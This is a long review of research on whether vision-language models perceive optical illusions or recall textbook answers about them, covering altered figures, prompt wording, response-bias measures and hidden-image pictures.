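Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 94% of the real differences between plain lines, but only 1% when the same lines had fins. The fins seem to have triggered the answer "equal", most likely because Sonnet recognised the figure. Coarse vision doesn't explain the drop, because Sonnet detected the differences without the fins. A general preference for "equal" doesn't explain it either, because that would have lowered Sonnet's score on the unequal controls. And if the fins had affected Sonnet as they affect people, it would have called the original shafts unequal.

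Qwen3-VL-235B got 99% of the altered figures right, so the fins don't make the comparison impossible, although a different vision encoder may handle them differently. This makes it less likely that models answer "equal" because the fins make the ends of the shafts hard to locate. Strangely, Qwen3-VL-235B did far worse without the fins. It also scored 100% on the original Ebbinghaus figures and 0% on the altered ones, so it seems to compare the lengths of the shafts in the first illusion but repeat the well-known answer in the Ebbinghaus illusion.

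GPT-5's result is less clear. It missed nearly every difference between lines with fins, but it also missed 45% of the differences between plain lines. Recognizing the illusion probably explains the additional failures with fins, and something else probably explains the rest.

Sun and colleagues treat the fins-only pictures as a pure test of memory, since a model that calls absent lines equal can't have compared them. But the question implies that there are two lines, and fins are lines too. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the textbook answer for all of the fins-only pictures but only 55% of the complete originals. A test of memory should not give the highest possible score to a model that so often departs from the textbook answer. The matching Ebbinghaus test, which shows the surrounding discs without the central ones, is also hard to interpret. All the Claude and Qwen models scored 0% on it, as would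 any model that sensibly answered "no" to both questions because the central discs were missing.

The type of illusion also matters. Sun's team found that the Claude models' accuracy was lower on the altered figures than on their controls by 25.8 points for length and 2.1 points for colour. The Qwen models showed the reverse pattern, with gaps of 1.1 points for length and 10.4 points for colour.

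### Why the plain differences went unnoticed

Across all 27 illusions, the best model got only 66% of the unequal controls right, and all seven Qwen models got 30% or less. These pictures contain no famous figure that could prompt a recalled answer, so either the differences were too small for the models to detect, or the models tend to say "equal" when they haven't found a difference.

Sun's team graded the size of the changes by "perturbation strength", but neither the paper nor its supplement states what difference in length, colour or angle each strength represents. The file names in *VI Probe* suggest an answer for the Müller-Lyer figure. Its strengths run from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 1.1 to 1.5, in steps of 0.1, omitting 1.0. These look like multipliers, where 1.0 would leave the shafts equal. If so, the smallest changes are 10%, and a strength of 0.5 is a much larger change than one of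 0.9.

In the paper, GPT-5's accuracy on the unequal controls fell from 70% to 25% as strength increased. If greater strength means a bigger difference between the two plain lines, accuracy should have risen, because a bigger difference should be easier to see. The multiplier interpretation doesn't fully explain the fall either, since the difference would first shrink and then grow again. Until the team clarifies the scale, the curves are poor evidence about how models respond to larger changes.

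The paper also gives conflicting accuracies for GPT-5 on altered figures. It reports 0% to 5% at every strength in one place, but 45% to 55% for OpenAI's leading models at strengths of plus and minus 0.5 in another. The higher range can't be right for GPT-5, because scoring 45% at two of the ten strengths would make its average at least 9%, and its average was 4.45%.

The team also had people judge some of the pictures, and marked the strength at which people noticed about 95% of the changes. With the inducers present, most models already failed below that strength, and many still failed well above it. Failures below it mean little, since people miss some of those changes too. The higher-strength failures are more serious, but their number depends on the same unclear scale. If the Müller-Lyer strengths are multipliers, some of the alterations would lengthen the shaft with arrowheads, and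 the illusion could hide the difference from people.

Comparing each altered figure with its own control avoids the problem, because both contain the same difference, whatever its size. This comparison is evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied on recall for the Müller-Lyer figure. It is much weaker evidence of recall in models that also missed the difference in the control.

### What an instruction changed

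In another experiment, Sun's team added a long instruction before the question. It told the model to "base your judgment exclusively on direct visual perception", to set aside world knowledge and typical patterns, and to weigh the evidence for "equal" against the evidence for "not equal". They reported the effect on the 11 size illusions, which comprise 121 originals and 1,210 altered figures. GPT-5 changed more than any other model:

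| GPT-5 on size illusions | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 98.35% | 14.05% | −84.30 |
| Altered figures | 1.98% | 65.95% | +63.97 |
| Equal controls | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0 |
| Unequal controls | 59.92% | 65.37% | +5.45 |

The instruction made GPT-5 answer "different" more often, whether or not there was a difference. GPT-5 got 119 of the 121 originals right without the instruction and only 17 with it, and its average over originals and altered figures fell from 50% to 40%. Sun and colleagues take the 65.95% as proof that GPT-5 can see the differences once something suppresses its memory, but a model that had begun to compare the shafts properly would still call equal ones equal.

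The controls rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that the instruction made GPT-5 more likely to say "different" about everything. That would have caused mistakes on the equal controls, and GPT-5 made none. The shift occurred almost entirely in pictures with inducers.

A likely reason is that the instruction changed the question from how long the lines are to how long they look. Someone following it could reasonably say that the original Müller-Lyer shafts differ in length, but would still say that two equal plain lines are equal. GPT-5 may have learned from text how the figure looks to people, or the inducers may have affected how it processed the picture. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and neither requires GPT-5 to have measured the altered figures.

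Other models changed less, and some improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 19 points on the originals and gained 28 on the altered figures, so its average rose from 50% to 55%. The clearest gain was on the controls, which have no inducers. Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 15.62% to 55.70% on the unequal controls and still got every equal control right. It must already have been able to detect many of those differences when it answered that the lines were equal. This is good evidence that a tendency to answer "equal" lowers scores even when there is no illusion to recall.

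On the size illusions, the visual hints raised accuracy on the originals for 13 of the 15 models but lowered it on the altered figures for 13. The average gain was about 6 points and the average loss about 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost 18 points on the altered figures. If the models had used the marks to measure, they should have gained on both. Books often print such guides over an illusion to show that the lines are equal, so the hints may have made the pictures look more like the textbook version.

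### Recall or response bias

The DataCV Challenge (2026) gave competitors the same problem, with yes/no questions about classic illusions and models they were not allowed to retrain. In one of the resulting papers, *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026), models without tools were nearly perfect on the original illusions and well below chance on the modified ones. The paper describes this as a bias towards answering that the illusion holds, and attributes it to training data in which almost every picture that resembles an illusion really is one.

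Recall and response bias overlap here, because a model could have learned the bias from captions about famous figures, but they lead to different predictions. If a model is relying on recall, it should fail on figures it recognises and do well on plain lines with the same difference, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does on the Müller-Lyer figure. A general bias towards "equal" should make the model miss differences in the plain lines too. Many of the Qwen results fit this second pattern, and GPT-5 shows signs of both. An unfamiliar drawing might be enough to stop recall, but it would do nothing about a bias that also affects plain lines.

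Recall also doesn't easily explain errors on illusions that models don't recognise. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (November 2026) used a little-known figure in which people misjudge where a line would end up if it continued. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash could all name the Müller-Lyer and Kanizsa figures, but neither they nor Qwen2.5-VL-32B could name this one. The models still chose the same wrong target as people. The study found that they encode the line's true direction accurately and that the error arises in the late layers of the language model. A model that can't identify the figure is unlikely to be repeating a stock answer about it. The models also made the human mistake, whereas recall usually produces the physically correct answer for an original illusion.

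### Models from the second half of 2026

Models released in mid or late 2026 appear to have no published results on VI-Probe or Ullman's pictures. Watanabe's October tests included real differences of 10%, but only in the controls. It is therefore unknown whether the newest models still call the shafts equal when one is lengthened and the fins stay in place.

The closest evidence is in *Telling Is Not Seeing* (October 2026). It recreated ten types of illusion from an earlier experiment in which 256 people had made quick choices, such as which of two red lines was longer. The context sometimes pointed to the right answer and sometimes to the wrong one. The study measured the illusion effect as the error rate with misleading context minus the error rate with helpful context. Anthropic's Opus showed 1% of the human effect, OpenAI's Sol 8% and Google's Gemini 20%.

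When the researchers asked these models to estimate how often people go wrong about these illusions, the estimates implied between 65% and 85% of the real effect. The models could therefore predict that a figure would mislead people and still choose correctly themselves. This counts against the idea that recognising an illusion prevents a model from using the picture.

The test does not settle how models respond to altered figures, though, because asking which line is longer implies that one of them is. This leaves no room for a model's stock answer that "they are equal", whereas VI-Probe's question, whether the lines are equal, invites it. Instructions still strongly affect at least one of the newer models. When the researchers told Gemini to answer as a young adult, its illusion effect rose from 20% to 84% of the human value, while similar instructions barely changed the answers of Opus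 and Sol.

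## When the question is how the picture looks

GPT-5's answers changed when Sun and colleagues told it to rely on its visual perception, probably because it then reported how long the lines look instead of how long they are. For his November 2026 study of this difference in wording, Watanabe showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 the same pictures with eight versions of the question, seven about appearance and one about the physical facts.

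### Eight ways to ask about one picture

Watanabe's program drew each of the 25 illusions in a normal form, a reversed form and a control form without the inducers. It made four versions of each form with different colours, sizes and positions, making 300 images in total. The models can't have seen these drawings in training, although they must have seen many others like them.

Thirteen of the illusions involve a comparison, such as judging which of two lines is longer, and reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other side. The other twelve involve a yes/no question, such as whether two lines look parallel. Their reversed form is a variant with the same expected answer, as when Wundt's figure replaces Hering's.

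| Step | What the prompt tells the model | What it asks about the Müller-Lyer lines |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact: the line that should look shorter is slightly longer | Which looks longer |
| 0 | Nothing | Which looks longer |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances | Which looks longer |
| 2 | Nothing | Which is actually longer |
| 3 | That the picture is an illusion | Which looks longer |
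| 4 | That it is an illusion of length | Which looks longer |
| 5 | The name of the illusion | Which looks longer |
| 6 | The truth: the lines are equal | Which looks longer |

The model had to answer in one word, here "top", "bottom" or "same". Watanabe wrote three paraphrases of each step and gave each one to the models 16 times, with thinking mode off and on. That makes 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each setting, or 460,800 for all four. The total makes the study look more precise than it is, because the answers concern only 25 figures and the results vary a lot between figures.

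Thinking mode let the models reason before answering but did not require it. Haiku reasoned before 99% of its answers and Sonnet before only 31%, so most of the "Sonnet with thinking" answers were given without reasoning first.

### Measuring whether answers follow the picture

The simplest measure is the share of answers that match the illusion, but a model can give such answers without being affected by the inducers, for example because it tends to answer "top" whatever the picture shows. Such biases can be extreme. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose at random between equivalent options. When asked for a random whole number between −10 and 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older relative of the Sonnet in Watanabe's study, gave the same number every time.

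For the comparisons, Watanabe therefore used a direction measure, D:

D = answers naming the illusion side / answers naming either side

He pooled the answers to the normal and reversed images and left out the answer "same". Suppose a model sees each form of the Müller-Lyer figure ten times and says "top" eight times and "bottom" twice, whatever the fins do:

| | Normal (top should look longer) | Reversed (bottom should look longer) | Total |
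|---|---|---|---|
| Names the illusion side | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Names the other side | 2 | 8 | 10 |

D is 10/20, or 0.5, and it would also be 0.5 if the model said "top" every time. A model that picks the shaft with outward fins nine times out of ten in each form has a D of 18/20, or 0.9. A D well below 0.5 means the answers follow the inducers in the wrong direction.

D has two weaknesses. First, it can rest on very few answers. A model that answers "same" 18 times and names the illusion side twice gets a perfect 1.0. Watanabe therefore counted an effect as driven by the picture only if at least 10% of the answers named a side. Second, the preference for "top" cancels out only if the model names a side about equally often in both forms. If it answered "top" for all ten normal images and two of the reversed ones, and "same" for the other eight, D would be 10/12, or 0.83, even though the model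 never answered "bottom".

D doesn't work for yes/no questions, so Watanabe used a second measure for those, the stimulus effect Δ:

Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images − share of illusion answers on control images

If a model labels a pattern as moving in 18 of 20 illusion images and in 9 of 10 controls, both shares are 90% and Δ is zero. Despite the high rate, the part of the picture that makes people see movement had no effect on the model's answers.

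### The truth did not remove the illusion answers

Illusion answers nearly disappeared with the physical question and returned with the appearance questions. The table gives D as an average over the 13 comparisons. The last column shows for how many of the 25 figures the effect still depended on the picture after the model had been told the truth.

| Setting | Illusion answers, physical question | Illusion answers, appearance question after the truth | D, neutral question | D, after the truth | Figures with an effect |
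|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 |

The wording inflates the 71% to 89% figures. In step 6, the model is told that the lines are equal and then asked which looks longer "even so", which makes "same" an odd reply. D is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on how often the model names a side. For Sonnet with thinking, the 95% confidence interval for D after the model is told the lines are equal runs from 0.74 to 0.96, well above 0.5. Haiku without thinking also named sides, but on average its choices hardly followed the inducers.

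Telling the models that the picture was an illusion, what kind it was, or what it was called didn't reduce the illusion answers. Warning them not to be fooled by appearances did, especially with thinking on. That is a reasonable response, since someone given that warning may take the question to be about the facts.

When given a false fact about the control images, Sonnet usually named the line described as longer in the prompt, choosing the other one in only 16% of its side answers. On the illusion images, the same kind of statement contradicted the illusion, and the models' side answers mostly went against the statement, with D between 0.81 and 0.87. So Sonnet wasn't simply following the prompt. The result means less for Haiku without thinking, because it named the opposite line in 69% of its side answers even on the controls. It seems to have read "even so" as a hint that the answer must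 be the other line.

### Müller-Lyer, Ponzo and Jastrow

The averages include some figures on which Sonnet was perfectly consistent and others on which it ignored the inducers. Three of the figures show this range. The third is the Jastrow figure, in which two identical curved strips are placed one above the other and the lower one looks longer. In each cell, the first number is D for the neutral question and the second is D after the truth.

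| Setting | Müller-Lyer | Ponzo | Jastrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.74*, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.46 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.88*, 0.75 | none, 0.54 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.23, 0.38 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.13*, 0.50 |

\* Fewer than 10% of the answers named a side. "None" means that no answer did.

When Sonnet said one of the Müller-Lyer shafts looked longer, it almost always chose the one with outward fins, wherever the program had drawn it, so a preference for "top" can't explain the pattern. Haiku did something similar only in thinking mode, and even then it chose the other shaft in about one in six of the answers that named one.

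On the Ponzo figure, Sonnet's D is 0.50, as it would be if Sonnet always chose the same bar. Reversing the converging lines should make the other bar look longer, but it didn't affect Sonnet's choices. An inability to compare lengths doesn't explain this, because the models got 99% of the real differences between the plain bars right. On the Jastrow figure, Sonnet without thinking leaned the wrong way, and no setting showed a reliable effect in the human direction after the truth. The vertical-horizontal figure, in which an upright line looks longer than a level one of the same length, also produced no reliable effect in that direction, although Watanabe isn't sure what people would see in his reversed version.

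The way people write about these figures may explain the scores. Descriptions of the Müller-Lyer illusion usually identify the longer-looking shaft by its fins, which still works when the fins change places. Descriptions of the Ponzo and Jastrow illusions often say only that the upper bar or the lower strip looks longer, which is wrong for a reversed drawing. A model that had learned these descriptions would score about 1.0 on the Müller-Lyer figure and 0.5 on the other two. This is speculation, but Watanabe has published every answer, so anyone can check whether Sonnet kept choosing the upper bar.

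Other figures, including the Ebbinghaus discs, the checker shadow and the Hering figure, gave strong effects in every setting except Haiku without thinking. In the simplest colour contrast figure, two patches of the same colour look different because their backgrounds differ. Haiku without thinking had a D of 0.00 on the neutral question for this figure, while the other three settings all had a D of 1.00. No fixed preference gives a D of zero, so Haiku's answers must have depended on the backgrounds, but they were the opposite of people's.

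### Illusion answers without an illusion

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even in control images, where the program had removed the cause of the illusion. The Fraser spiral is a set of separate circles made of twisted cords, and the twist makes them look like one spiral. The models called it a spiral with or without the twist. They also reported movement in the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, which are circles of small tilted shapes, and in the Ouchi pattern, a disc of small rectangles on a background of rectangles turned the other way. They reported the same movement in at least 94% of the control images. Ullman had found the same type of error in older models with his ducks and unequal lines.

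Most people see the Pinna-Brelstaff rings turn only when they move their head towards or away from the page. A model that receives one still picture has no head movements to set off the effect, so any report of motion almost certainly comes from recognising the rings.

The control for the Kanizsa triangle turns the missing wedges outwards, so people no longer see a white triangle with crisp edges. The models reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of these images. This answer may be partly reasonable, since the three discs mark the corners of a triangle. But Sonnet was much less likely to report a triangle in the real illusion. With thinking on, its Δ for the neutral question was −0.45, so it answered "yes" for only about half of the pictures in which people see the triangle most clearly. A model that saw the illusion as people do, or remembered it well from textbooks, would be expected to report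 the triangle more often in the real illusion than in the control.

The two models responded differently to the rotating snakes. In all four settings, at least 92% of answers described the control rings as turning, although people see those rings as still. On the illusion, Haiku named the same direction however the program ordered the light and dark segments. Sonnet with thinking almost always named the direction that people would see, with a D of 0.99. It was therefore using the order of the segments at least to choose a direction, even though it also reported motion in the control rings. Without thinking, its D was 0.61 on the neutral question and 0.94 after Watanabe told it that the rings were still.

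The models failed in the opposite way on the scintillating grid, in which dark spots seem to flash at the crossings of grey lines. The illusion is strong and well known, yet the models hardly ever gave the illusion answer to the neutral question, with or without the inducers. If they always recited what people see in famous pictures, they should have given that answer here.

### Networks that learn illusions without language

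Some networks reproduce illusions without having been trained on any text about them, so a VLM's vision could in principle do the same. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained a network called PredNet to predict the next frame of a video, using about 530,000 frames from cameras on the caps of Disney World visitors. They then gave it 20 copies of a still picture of the rotating snakes, had it predict the frames that would follow, and measured how far things shifted from one predicted frame to the next.

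The predicted rings turned in the direction people see, even when one picture contained four rings, some turning clockwise and others anticlockwise. Rings with the same colours in an order that looks still to people produced almost no rotation. However, Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) repeated the work in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* and found that the effect varied between trained copies of the network. Some of the original team reported a more favourable result in a follow-up, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022). They gave such networks 1,500 pictures and report that the networks clearly separated motion illusions from ordinary photographs and paintings.

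Illusions of brightness and colour may arise in even simpler networks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained tiny networks with a single hidden layer to remove noise or blur from photographs or to correct their colours. They passed illusions through the networks and compared the output values of patches that had been identical in the input. The network for removing noise shifted the patches in the same direction as human perception in four of five grey illusions. The other two networks each shifted them in the opposite direction in one of those four. Changing the size of the pattern could also make an effect disappear. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) warn that the networks' response can differ significantly from people's even where the illusion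 deceives both.

These results make it plausible that a network trained on ordinary images would treat equal greys as different when their surroundings differ. They don't show that this happens in the vision encoder of a VLM, which usually has a different training task, or that it would affect what the VLM writes. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) examined the internal responses of six image models trained to remove noise and three trained for recognition. On 35 colour illusions, the denoising models responded more strongly to the illusion. Copying this response into the processing of a picture without the illusion did not measurably change the output, so a network can represent an illusion internally without any visible effect on what it produces.

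At least one illusion is missing from the vision networks that researchers have tried. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026), a study from York University in Toronto, used the motion aftereffect, in which a stationary object appears slightly too far left after people have watched stripes drift to the right for some time. In the study, 22 people watched drifting stripes and then clicked on the centre of an object that appeared for a tenth of a second. The perceived position differed by 0.33 degrees of visual angle between the two directions of drift.

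They also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. The position they read out from the neurons differed by 0.84 degrees in the same direction, although only the shift after rightward motion was statistically significant on its own. In five image-recognition networks with artificial fatigue added to their units, the difference was below 0.002 degrees. In two networks that process sequences of images, it was still at most 0.019 degrees.

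The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026), which in October presented the result as a general gap between AI and biological vision. None of the networks was a VLM. The aftereffect depends on what the viewer saw before the test picture, so a network that processes each image separately can't have it, however human its vision is otherwise. The Müller-Lyer and checker shadow illusions each need only one picture, so the York result isn't evidence about them.

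### Having the illusion or describing it

Sonnet may answer consistently about the Müller-Lyer figure because the fins change how it represents the length of the shafts, which would be something like having the illusion. Or it may have learned how people describe such figures, so that it recognises which shaft has the outward fins and reports that people see that one as longer. Watanabe says he can't tell from his data which explanation is right.

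D doesn't show whether a model misjudges the lengths. It rules out a preference for "top", and a high value means that the model's answers depend on the fins. But a model that applied the written rule "the shaft with outward fins looks longer" would also score 1.00, without misjudging any length.

The correct answers to the physical question don't settle the matter either. Sonnet almost never gave illusion answers to such questions, whereas it should sometimes have called one shaft longer if the fins distorted its estimate of length. But it could have known from text that the shafts are equal. A person who knows the figure also answers "the same" and still sees a difference.

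Thinking mode provides better evidence, at least for Haiku. A model's vision encoder has finished processing the picture before the model starts to write, so reasoning can't create a distortion there. Without thinking, Haiku judged the plain Müller-Lyer lines almost perfectly, but its choices between the shafts with fins were close to chance. If the fins had distorted the lengths, those choices should already have leaned towards the outward fins. D rose to 0.84 only with thinking on. In a pilot, the models identified the illusion and its typical answer in their summarised thinking before they replied. Haiku therefore seems to have worked out what people see. This argument doesn't apply to Sonnet, whose D was 1.00 even without thinking, though Sonnet may know the figure well enough to give the typical answer directly.

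The control images also favour the second interpretation, since a model that reports an illusion where there is none is describing a type of figure rather than the particular image. The failures on the Ponzo and Jastrow figures are weaker evidence, because someone who sees one illusion strongly may see another weakly. A model could conceivably be susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion but not the Ponzo.

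An illusion that models don't know from text would be a cleaner test, and *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* tried to use one. In this figure, a short sloping line would hit the top dot in a set of 11 if extended to the right edge. The average choice of the 131 people in the study was between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and only six people chose the top dot. Five VLMs also picked dots that were too low.

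This resemblance is less impressive than it sounds, because the correct dot is at the top, so every error is too low. The study's illusion index runs from 0 for the correct dot to 10 for the lowest one, and a model that always chose the middle dot would score 5. Two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 4.9 and 5.2. Sonnet 4.6's answers also averaged 4.3 when it counted from the top and 4.0 when it counted from the bottom, although those numbers refer to different dots. It may have tended to give the same number regardless of the picture, as it did when Zheng and colleagues asked it for random numbers. The scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 Instant, 6.0 and 7.8, are harder to dismiss, but people scored only 4.2.

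The evidence from inside Qwen2.5-VL-32B has a similar problem. The researchers could read the correct dot from the output of its vision encoder with an average error of 0.7 dots, which is good evidence that the encoder doesn't cause the mistake. In the middle layers of the language model, "1" was the leading answer, and later layers replaced it with numbers around 5. The study interprets this as a correct answer being overwritten. But the correct answer for the picture they used is 1, and "1" might lead in those layers for any picture. A figure whose correct dot lies in the middle of the column would settle both questions, and the researchers recommend using one.

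Learned descriptions explain more of the results than a human-like illusion does. The case for this explanation is fairly strong for Haiku and for the five figures with failed controls. It is less certain for Sonnet on brightness and colour figures, because small networks without any language produce similar effects on such figures.

### No real differences under the fins

Both models in Watanabe's study come from Anthropic, so the results may not hold for models from OpenAI, Google or the Chinese laboratories. He also tested no people, but took the expected direction of each illusion from the literature, and some of his drawings may affect people weakly or not at all. Even where the direction is certain, D measures only how often a model chooses a side. A model could have a D of 1.00 whether the shaft seems 1% longer or 25% longer.

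The study also can't show whether models still miss changes to a famous figure, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the Müller-Lyer lines, because the real 10% differences appear only in the control images. In every illusion image that involves a comparison, the two things are equal, so a model can output a memorized "they are the same" and always be correct on the physical question.

The missing images would be easy to add, since Watanabe's drawing program is public. Suppose the shaft with arrowheads is 330 pixels long and the one with outward fins is 300. If asked which shaft is actually longer, a model that measures would choose the one with arrowheads, and a model that recites would answer "same". A model that has the illusion might also answer "same", or even choose the shorter shaft, depending on how strong its illusion is. Lengthening the arrowhead shaft a few pixels at a time would distinguish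 the model with the illusion from the one that recites, because the model with the illusion would switch to the correct answer once the real difference outweighed the effect of the fins. The length at which it switched would measure the illusion the way experimenters measure it in people.

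## Pictures hidden in coarse patterns and coloured dots

Some tests hide what the model has to report, unlike the Müller-Lyer illusion, where the lines are in plain view and the model only has to compare them. One kind of picture shows an ordinary scene, such as a castle above a lake, but anyone who squints or steps back sees a word or an animal spread across the whole picture. The other kind copies the Ishihara plates that doctors use to test for colour blindness, in which the dots that form a digit differ from the surrounding dots only in colour. Models from 2024 and 2025 failed most of these tests, while people with enough time read nearly all of the pictures.

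### How a word gets into a landscape

The method starts with a mask, a plain picture of black letters on white. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion, builds a scene from a written description in many small steps, and an add-on called ControlNet steers each step towards light and dark areas that follow the mask. A setting called the conditioning strength controls how strong this effect is. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, made 112 such pictures at strengths between 1.2 and 1.4. Below that range people could not see the hidden content, and above it the scenes looked unnatural.

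In the finished picture, the mask remains mostly as a slight difference in average brightness across broad areas. Where a letter crosses the castle wall, the stones are a little darker than elsewhere, but neighbouring stones and windows differ from each other by much more.

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark repeats across a picture. A Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of such patterns. A low-pass filter keeps only the patterns that repeat a few times, which blurs the picture. Shrinking the picture (downsampling) has nearly the same effect, because each new pixel is the average of a block of old ones.

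Suppose a picture 1024 pixels wide contains a letter with strokes 60 pixels wide. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the pixels inside the letter are 20 units darker on average, and the scenery makes individual pixels vary randomly by about 40 units. Averaging each block of *n* pixels divides the random variation by the square root of *n*, but keeps the 20-unit difference as long as the strokes are wider than a block.

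| Width after shrinking | Old pixels in each new one | Spread of the scenery | Width of a stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 1 | 40 units | 60 pixels |
| 256 | 16 | 10 units | 15 pixels |
| 64 | 256 | 2.5 units | 3.8 pixels |
| 16 | 4,096 | 0.6 units | 0.9 pixels |

At full size, the letter's 20 units are half the spread of the scenery, but when the image is shrunk to 64 pixels they are eight times the spread. At 16 pixels the strokes start to merge. Real scenery fades more slowly than in this example, because a feature such as a dark window covers many neighbouring pixels, but the letter is still easiest to read at an intermediate size.

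A vision encoder could in principle do this averaging, since the average brightness of a patch is easy to compute from its pixels. But a letter 600 pixels high covers about 43 rows of 14-pixel patches, so to read it the encoder has to compare faint differences in average brightness across hundreds of patches and ignore the sharp detail inside each. As with small differences in length, training on captions does little to reward this.

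If coarseness is the obstacle, larger letters should be harder to read. *SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) found this pattern. The researchers hid digits, letters and Chinese characters in pictures of 1000 by 1000 pixels, some with generated scenes and some with artificial textures such as stripes. On the textures, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4% of the small characters (up to 150 pixels), 17.1% of the medium ones and 1.7% of the large ones (600 pixels or more). The largest were mostly Chinese characters, but this explains little of the drop, because Gemini read 91.4% of the large ones on a white background.

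### Shrinking and blurring the picture

HC-Bench, by Li and colleagues, contains 112 pictures. Half hide a word and half hide an object, such as a cat or Cologne Cathedral. In 2025 the team asked 11 models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, what each picture contained and whether anything was hidden in it. Scores ranged from 0% to 5.36%. When the question named the hidden word or object, for example "a cat silhouette", the best score rose only to 10.71%. The team then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, and the same models scored between 91.07% and 100%.

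Scores did jump after the pictures were shrunk, but the new scores may be too high. The team seems to have allowed the second question, which gives away the answer, whenever a model failed the first. Every picture contains something hidden, so a model could have earned some of those points by saying yes.

They attribute the failure to redundancy, because a full-size picture gave about 1,000 nearly identical patch lists and a shrunken one about 10. Much of that drop occurs simply because a smaller picture has fewer patches. LLaVA-1.5, however, enlarges every small picture to a fixed size before encoding it, so the number of patches stays the same. Its score on hidden words still rose from 0% to 91.07% with shrunken pictures, which suggests that the blur matters more than the number of patches.

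Tu and colleagues combined blurring and shrinking. For a 1000-pixel picture, their strongest filter keeps only patterns that repeat up to six times across it, and their weakest keeps those that repeat up to 25 times. The program then shrinks each filtered copy, pastes it onto a white background and gives the model three of these copies along with the original. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score across all the hidden characters from 13.0% to 84.0%. The table gives separate results for textures and scenes, and includes results for people who saw the unprocessed pictures.

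| March 2026 | Textures, original | Textures, with copies | Scenes, original | Scenes, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7% | 87.3% | 3.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.0% | 88.6% | 4.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.5% | 83.5% | 4.9% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 62.9% | 3.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 58.6% | 3.5% | 41.9% |
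| People | 99.5% | – | 99.0% | – |

The human scores come from ten volunteers with no time limit, all of whom squinted or moved away from the screen. When the same ten saw each picture for only one second, their accuracy fell to 60.0%. People therefore also depend heavily on changing what reaches their eyes, which a model given one fixed picture can't do. This explains only part of the gap, because 60.0% is still far above any model's score on the original pictures.

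In December 2024, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues published *Illusory VQA*, which tested models on pictures with hidden digits, clothes, animals or short strings of characters, and on pictures with nothing hidden as a control. GPT-4o identified 34.9% of the animal pictures correctly, and 84.0% after the team blurred them and removed the colour. On the digits, its score rose from 37.5% to 68.0%. People, who saw the unblurred pictures, scored 93.0% on the animals and 96.7% on the digits. BLIP-2, an older model, scored 93.7% on the blurred animals. The team describes this as outperforming humans, but the lead is under one point and the people didn't have the benefit of blurring. LLaVA-1.5 scored 9.02% on the digits both with and without blurring, about what a model would get by always choosing the same one of the 11 options.

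### Where shrinking stops working

*ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested these remedies in September 2026 on 6,000 new pictures made at three conditioning strengths. Half of the pictures hide four-letter strings, split evenly between real and invented words, and the other half hide the outlines of objects. The model tested was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from early 2025.

| Conditioning strength | Words, full size | Words, shrunk to 40 pixels | Outlines, full size | Outlines, shrunk to 40 pixels | Outlines, recovered mask |
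|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 45.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 68.8% | 5.5% | 18.1% | 65.6% |
| 2.0 | 6.9% | 82.9% | 12.3% | 37.4% | 69.6% |

Shrinking the pictures works well for words embedded at high strength, but poorly for faint words or outlines. The last column shows the team's own method, in which a small network redraws the original mask from the finished picture and the VLM then reads the drawing. Its success shows that the faint pictures still contain enough information to identify many of the outlines, but people may not be able to see them. Li's team used the same kind of generator and rejected strengths below 1.2 because people couldn't see the hidden images, so the models' failures at 1.0 may not show any difference between models and people.

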